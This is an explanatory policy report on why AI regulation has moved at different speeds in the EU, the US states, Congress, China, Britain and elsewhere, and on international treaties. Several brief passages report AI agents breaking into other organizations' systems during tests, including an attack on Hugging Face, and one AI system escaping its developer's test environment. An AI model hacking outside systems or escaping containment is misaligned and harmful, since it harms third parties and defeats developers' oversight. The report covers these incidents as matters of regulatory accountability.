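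One explanation is that nobody had to wait for a harmonised standard. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it points developers to the code instead. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories of that chapter agree to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, set limits on acceptable risk in advance, and report serious incidents. The code is quicker to produce than a standard but gives companies less protection, because following it creates no legal presumption that they comply.

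Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign because it said the code went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta therefore has to show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way, and xAI has to do the same for the duties covered by the other two chapters.

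The rules for these models also have a single enforcer, the Commission, so they did not depend on 27 governments setting up authorities. And the rules apply to far fewer companies, since most businesses that use AI don't train general-purpose models. Officials can meet with a few dozen developers to settle unclear points, but they can't meet with every company that makes hiring software or lifts.

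The hacking incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, can't explain why the Commission got its enforcement powers on time. The Commission had left the enforcement date out of its proposal to delay parts of the law eight months earlier, and the Parliament had voted before the incidents came to light. The incidents may, however, have affected how the Commission used those powers.

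### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office.

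The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, the Office expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to a Ukrainian news report, *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. The Commission did not name them.

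On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission was reported to be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

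The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during tests and it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers who spoke about the investigation think this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's power. The outcome may depend on which models were involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model, which makes them harder to bring under the Act than agents running on a model already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, a developer could do serious damage with an unreleased model without breaking the EU's main AI law.

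So far the Commission has publicly used only its mildest power, asking questions. In an open letter in November, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. According to Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, they also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they have used, and that the EU has little capacity to check those declarations.

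### Which causes of delay fit the record

Missing standards and staff best explain the timing of the high-risk delay. The standards were overdue long before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the part of the Act that did not need them kept its dates. If the Parliament and the Council delay the high-risk requirements again after the standards are finished, this explanation will have failed.

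Fear of losing ground to other countries also contributed, but less than the speeches about competitiveness suggest. The chief executives asked the EU to pause both parts of the Act, and it paused only the part for which standards were missing. Pressure from industry seems to have worked where the Commission also had a practical reason to give way. It probably had more influence on the permanent exemptions, which late standards can't explain.

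The pacing problem delayed the AI Act less than one might expect. The Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 52 for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and about 23 for its Digital Markets Act, so it was not unusually slow. Legislators had to rewrite the bill midway because of ChatGPT, but they settled the new chapter within six months of the Parliament's vote. The Omnibus took only eight months, which suggests that the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close and most parties want the same thing.

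The original proposal also illustrates the risk of regulating early. The Commission acted before most governments and designed its law around products with a fixed purpose. About a year and a half later, general-purpose chatbots became the most prominent form of AI.

Regulators know less about AI models than the companies developing them, which has affected the Act's enforcement more than its timing. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Act already required developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this covers unreleased models.

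## Why does the United States have state AI laws but no general federal one?

A state can regulate almost any business that operates there unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. Congress has passed narrow AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate deepfakes. It has not passed a general one, so federal law displaces little of what the states do. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Many of the resulting laws cover particular uses, such as deepfakes in election campaigns. California and New York have also regulated the developers of frontier models, and Colorado has regulated software that helps make decisions about people.

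### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

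Wiener had already weakened the bill to get it through the legislature. He dropped a new state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties for lying to it, and the attorney general's power to seek fines before a model had caused or threatened harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

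Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law has no shutdown requirement, no audits and no general duty to prevent harm. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the cut-off.

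New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way, but after the legislature had voted. The version that passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

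Both states replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to disclose. The resulting laws should help with the information problem, since officials will no longer depend on victims alone to report incidents. But they let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Illinois's SB 315 would go further by adding independent audits. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other two states' laws.

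### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and the businesses using their software to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess each system's impact, review the system every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that it had discriminated. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, for which the maximum penalty in Colorado is $20,000.

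Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before its February 2026 start date. In 2025 they couldn't agree on a revision and instead postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April.

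Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. From January 2027, businesses must tell people when such software plays a material part in a decision about them, explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. xAI's suit could still delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

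Colorado replaced its AI Act in two weeks after two years of stalemate, so legislative speed was not the main obstacle. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to a wider worry about over-regulation, also seen in the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay of its own Act. That fits the fear of regulating first, but Polis had asked for changes in 2024, before the Trump administration's campaign or the EU's delay.

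| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Take reasonable care to prevent mass harm; yearly audit | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeats | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents in 15 days | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
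| New York RAISE Act (as rewritten) | Much the same | Much the same, but report incidents in 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Starts in January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Developers and business users of high-risk systems | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | $20,000 | Repealed before it started |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Developers and business users of decision-making software | Give notice, correct data, offer human review | $20,000 | Starts in January 2027 |

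### Congress refuses to suspend state laws

Federal policy on frontier models began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Republican leaders in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

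That vote overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the moratorium had real opponents in both parties. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* describes preemption as the Republicans' biggest internal disagreement on technology, because Republican-led states were writing their own rules and their governors defended them.

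A second attempt to preempt state AI laws followed in the autumn, through the annual defence bill. Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, quoted a Democratic state senator from Connecticut who called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because they would have removed state rules without putting a meaningful federal standard in their place.

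### What the president could do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 later that month. Besides calling for the list of "onerous" state laws and the task force to challenge them, the order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also asked officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would not override state child safety laws. Colorado's was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

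The Colorado suit appears to have been the administration's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex, and exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). This argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate discrimination. The task force would need another argument against those laws, such as that they burden trade between states too heavily, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in a 2023 case about state pork regulation.

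Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. EPIC's argument is mostly right as a matter of constitutional law, although an agency regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency that power. The order may still have had some effect, since a state that needs the broadband money or doesn't want to pay for a lawsuit may drop a bill.

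In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to enact. It recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, protect children, and create no new AI regulator. The recommendations were not binding, so they placed no new duties on developers.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combined preemption with a federal standard. Most of its 269 pages cover matters such as education, jobs and research. The part on frontier models largely follows SB 53. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

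Under the draft, a licensed outside auditor would also check every six months whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Neither California nor New York requires this. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but there is no accepted method for comparing the two. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only if they could prove wilful misconduct.

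In return, states could not regulate the development of any AI model for three years. Development includes training a model and deciding, before its release, whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate how companies sell and use AI, and laws that apply to businesses in general would still apply, so the states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI could probably continue. Some laws would be hard to classify. For example, a rule on how companies offer chatbots to children concerns use, but it may require them to train the model differently, which is development.

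The timing favours developers. Preemption would begin when the draft became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Preemption and the audit requirement would both lapse after three years, so each large developer would go through four or five audits before Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

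Obernolte and Trahan revised the frontier part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The bill would set a single national standard on transparency, audits and reporting, with requirements that increase with the size of the developer, according to Trahan's office (*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, had concerns about the June draft but welcomed the new bill's narrower preemption and strong audits. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

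A September draft of a stricter Senate bill would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California and New York had to drop a duty of care from their own bills. If the Senate passed such a law, companies would get uniform rules but lose much of what they had won in the states.

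### Why preemption blocks a deal

Outside the budget process, a bill generally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. In practice that takes votes from both parties, so either of two camps can block a federal AI law. Developers mostly want a single, light national rule. Consumer groups, many state officials and many safety advocates want strong rules and care less about whether those rules are the same in every state. Each camp compares a federal bill with what it expects to happen if Congress does nothing.

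A simple model shows when they can agree. Suppose both camps rate the strictness of rules on a scale from 0 to 10. Let D be the strictness that developers expect from the states over the next few years, and A the strictness that advocates expect. Let k be the extra strictness developers would accept in order to deal with one set of rules instead of many. Developers will accept a federal standard of strictness s if s ≤ D + k, and advocates will accept it if s ≥ A. A deal is therefore possible only if

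A ≤ D + k

If both camps expect state laws to reach a strictness of 5 and k is 1, both will accept any federal standard between 5 and 6. But suppose developers expect courts and the president to cut state laws back to 3, while advocates expect the states to tighten them to 6. Developers will then accept nothing above 4 and advocates nothing below 6, so they can't agree on a standard.

In this model, a costly patchwork of state laws makes agreement easier because it raises k. The camps' disagreement about the future prevents agreement. The December 2025 order may have made agreement harder by giving developers hope of getting rid of state laws without offering anything in return. The model also explains the two defeats of 2025, since both proposals came with little or no federal standard and s was therefore close to zero.

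Distrust about enforcement makes agreement even harder. State laws would lose their force on a fixed date, while the federal standard's effect would depend on how willing the current administration was to enforce it. Advocates who expect weak enforcement will demand a stricter standard on paper, and developers have to plan for a later administration enforcing it in full. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as the June draft would, is one way to reduce this problem.

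The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act, a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states add to it. A similar AI law would suit advocates but offer developers little, since they would still face different rules in different states. A three-year limit on preemption is closer to a compromise because it reduces what the states give up.

History suggests that Congress could agree on a federal AI law, though not easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the major laws preempting state rules on earlier technologies were typically bipartisan. It also found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area, and that differences between state laws are usually not enough to justify preemption. The best time to preempt seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are well established. AI may be near that point now, since SB 53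 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has yet to take effect.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown fast from a low base. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic disclosed $280,000, $720,000 and a little over $3 million for the same years. Meta spent far more, about $26 million in 2025, but its lobbyists also work on privacy, competition, child safety and many other issues, and its disclosure filings don't list AI spending separately.

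Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a national AI standard instead of state laws, started in August 2025. It reported about $50 million in donations for the second half of that year to the Federal Election Commission. Nearly all of it came in roughly equal parts from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group has advertised a total of $125 million, including pledges. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

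On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The figure comes from Anthropic rather than a filing, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. The dispute is therefore partly between AI companies, not only between industry and the public.

It is hard to tell how much this money achieved. Companies with large lobbying budgets lost both preemption fights in 2025. They did better with governors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul insisted on a weaker RAISE Act, but both had their own reasons to protect an industry that employs many people in their states. The campaign money may matter more as a threat, because a legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores might decide not to write a similar bill.

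### What the patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs is for privacy laws, not AI laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost companies outside each state about $100 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. This assumed that every state would pass its own law, but by 2025 about 20 had done so, and many had copied each other. The evidence for AI is thinner. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 law would make firms avoid the state. Nobody could test that claim because the law never took effect.

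So far, complying with several state laws instead of one seems to add little cost for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum shows that California, New York and Illinois largely share definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk. Where the laws differ, a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's usual 15 days. Audits in Illinois would cost more, but a company would not need to repeat them for states that don't require any.

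Companies can't comply with every state's law by following the strictest one if two states make conflicting demands or require separate audits of the same model. Neither has happened yet with frontier models, but either could if many more states pass laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that differences in definitions, which may seem minor, have often held up legislation.

The patchwork probably costs businesses that use AI, and small companies that build it into products, more than it costs model developers. These businesses face separate laws on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes, and often have no legal department. The June draft would have done little for them because it preempted only laws on the development of models. Those laws were already similar, and the more varied laws on use would have stayed in place. This weakens the argument that the draft would reduce costs,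 though its sponsors were also concerned about future conflicts between state laws.

Differences between states have also given Congress experience to draw on. Obernolte and Trahan took much of the frontier part of their draft from California's and New York's laws, and Illinois legislators had already passed a requirement for outside audits. Congress would have had far less of this experience if it had approved the ten-year moratorium in 2025.

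### After the midterms

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. In late 2025, senior House Democrats told Courier Newsroom that a national AI standard would be a first-year priority if they won back the House. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork.

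A Democratic majority can hold hearings, demand documents from developers and decide which bills get a vote. It still needs Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The election may also have given developers more reason to agree to a substantive federal standard, if they no longer expect Congress to suspend state laws without one. Advocates, in turn, may hold out for a stricter standard than they would have accepted in June.

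## Why do other countries regulate differently, and why does no treaty bind them?

China writes its AI rules quickly, and each rule covers one kind of system. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them.

| Rule | Public draft | In force | Time taken | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; file details of influential algorithms with the CAC |
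| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | Check users' identities; mark content that could mislead people |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| Labelling of AI-made content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |

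The EU needed 64 months to make its duties for general-purpose models enforceable, although its Act covers far more than any of these measures.

Chinese departments can move this fast because they rely on existing statutes, mainly on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so no legislature has to vote. They can also correct a draft quickly. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and output, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Three months later, the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that they don't offer to the public in China.

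The rules also reflect what the government worries about most. Whether a service needs a security assessment depends on its influence over public opinion, and generative services must uphold "core socialist values". Much less is required of a model that runs a factory. Sun, at the University of Turku, describes the method as "small steps and targeted cuts" and shows it spreading to other risks. A December 2025 draft deals with AI companions that manipulate users' emotions. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline under which organizations working on AI should set up ethics committees. Some systems, including those that make their own decisions where safety is at stake, also need a review by outside experts.

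### China's missing general law

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's report on the announcement, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Scholars have published drafts of their own, but neither official gave a date for the law.

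China's narrow rules probably explain part of the delay in passing a general AI law, because they already deal with the problems that officials find most urgent. A general law would also have to choose a lead department from several with a claim to the role. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes, normally considers a bill three times. A broad law could also burden Chinese developers while they are trying to catch up with American ones.

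A lack of interest in control is a less likely reason that China has no broad AI law. *AI Regulation*, from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, suggests that such a law would be partly intended to increase the government's hold on the AI sector. Waiting also limits the fines the government can impose. Where no statute sets a penalty, a department can generally fine a company no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is too little to matter to a large company.

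China still has no general AI law, more than three years after the State Council first planned one. The EU took about as long to get from its proposal to a statute in force. China has no competitive elections, no filibuster, and no court that can strike down a statute, so democratic procedure is probably not the main reason AI law is slow. Reconciling the interests of many departments and industries in one text seems to be slow under either system.

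Democratic procedure matters more for the narrow rules. An American agency can also write a rule in months, but companies can challenge it in court and the next administration can withdraw it. When xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, a federal court suspended enforcement within three weeks. A Chinese company has little prospect of getting a court to suspend a CAC rule. This makes Chinese rules quicker and more durable, but it also removes a check on bad ones, such as limits on political speech.

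China's commerce ministry, too, can act without a new statute. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The draft would add Chinese controls to the American ones on chips, so a company with customers in both countries may have to satisfy two governments with opposed interests.

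### Britain's postponed bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority that July. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the promise two weeks later but did not name a bill.

UK ministers first hoped to publish an AI bill before the end of 2024. By February 2025 they had delayed it until at least the summer, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, postponed it by at least another year because he wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright. Artists and the House of Lords had been fighting the government over the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

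In September 2026 Britain still relied on existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and product safety, to oversee AI. A government spokesperson conceded that this might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI safety while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

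The latest refusal came on 6 December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI in a BBC interview. His main reason was that developers might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds also opposed requiring independent tests before release by law, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such tests to become normal.

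Some of this fear is reasonable. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty over European rules, and Britain is a much smaller market, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell their models in the EU, where binding duties have applied since August 2025. A British law with similar duties would probably cost them little extra. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the EU's experience supports him. Reynolds has a stronger case against rules on training, because most training happens in other countries.

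Constantin reports that officials have a narrower worry, that a new regulator could end the early access companies voluntarily give the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. This access is valuable. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. But if the government avoids regulating companies in order to keep their goodwill, those companies gain influence over British policy. A legal right to test models would remove that influence, as long as companies kept selling in Britain.

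The government may want such a right in reserve. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October it proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position, unless the government intends to use the power only in an emergency.

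The British government's official reason for delaying regulation has changed from American policy to copyright to access to the technology. Dependence on the United States best explains the first and last of these. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes that the government pledged regulation but then concentrated on American investment and closer alignment with the US. Other medium-sized countries without frontier developers of their own similarly tend to put access ahead of strict rules.

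### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

South Korea and Japan have both passed general AI laws, with very different duties.

| | South Korea: AI Basic Act | Japan: AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | December 2024 | May 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | September 2025 |
| Main duties | Tell users about AI and label its output; manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring; assess the safety of the largest models | Companies should cooperate with government policy; the government may investigate harm and give advice |
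| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
| Grace period | At least one year before fines | None needed |

Like the EU's law, South Korea's singles out sensitive uses, but the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model several hundred times as much. The Korean law may still change behaviour, because regulators can order a company to correct a violation and large foreign developers must appoint a local representative. Japan's law creates no binding rule for companies in the sense used here. It relies on older laws covering matters such as privacy and copyright, and on advice from officials. Japanese companies often follow this advice, but foreign developers may be less inclined to.

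Brazil's Senate passed a bill closer to the European model in December 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's Brazilian turnover. To get the bill through, senators took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. The Chamber of Deputies set up a committee to study the bill but had not voted on it by the end of 2025. One dispute is over a requirement that developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training.

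Other bills have stalled over matters that have little to do with dangerous AI. Canada's failed AI bill was part of a larger package on privacy, so disagreement over either half could hold up both. Kyle's decision to add copyright delayed the British bill. A bill that covers more subjects can gather more supporters, but it also gives more people a reason to oppose it. China's rules mostly avoid this problem because they are narrow.

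These examples give limited support to the idea of a "Brussels effect", in which countries copy EU rules because their companies have to follow them anyway. Chatham House argues that this has not happened for AI and that many countries likely to copy the EU have turned away from strict regulation. South Korea and Brazil did borrow the EU's method of sorting systems by risk, but neither has so far put penalties comparable to the EU's into effect.

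### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. China did not take part in the negotiations.

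States that join the convention must make sure public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide some way to complain, and consider whether to ban certain uses. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The negotiators added this choice largely to keep the United States' support, and it lets a state do fairly little about private developers.

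The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could matter for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which the EU's AI Act may not cover because of its own exemption for research.

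Signing the convention commits a state to little until the state ratifies it, which means formally accepting its obligations. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. It opened for signature in September 2024, and at the end of 2025 it had more than a dozen signatories, including Britain and the EU, but was not yet in force. Once it is, no international court or regulator will be able to fine a company under it. States will report on their progress to a conference of the parties, and enforcement will depend on their own laws.

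### The United Nations and the summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize the evidence on risks and benefits each year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

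The panel could help governments agree on the facts, without which they are unlikely to agree on rules. Disagreement about the facts also slows national laws. But the panel's experts can't require developers to provide information. Chatham House adds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to follow AI closely, and that because it seeks consensus, its agreements tend to contain only what the least willing country will accept.

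A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The US, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and access, and the US and Britain refused to sign its final declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Over time, more countries took part in the summits, and the declarations dealt less with danger.

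China is also building its own institution. On 6 November 2026 its legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in 2025, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. It gives China a forum that the US does not dominate. It may not limit what developers can do, because a treaty can establish an organization without giving it power over companies.

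### What the US and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks restarted under President Trump through trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September 2026, and that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks.

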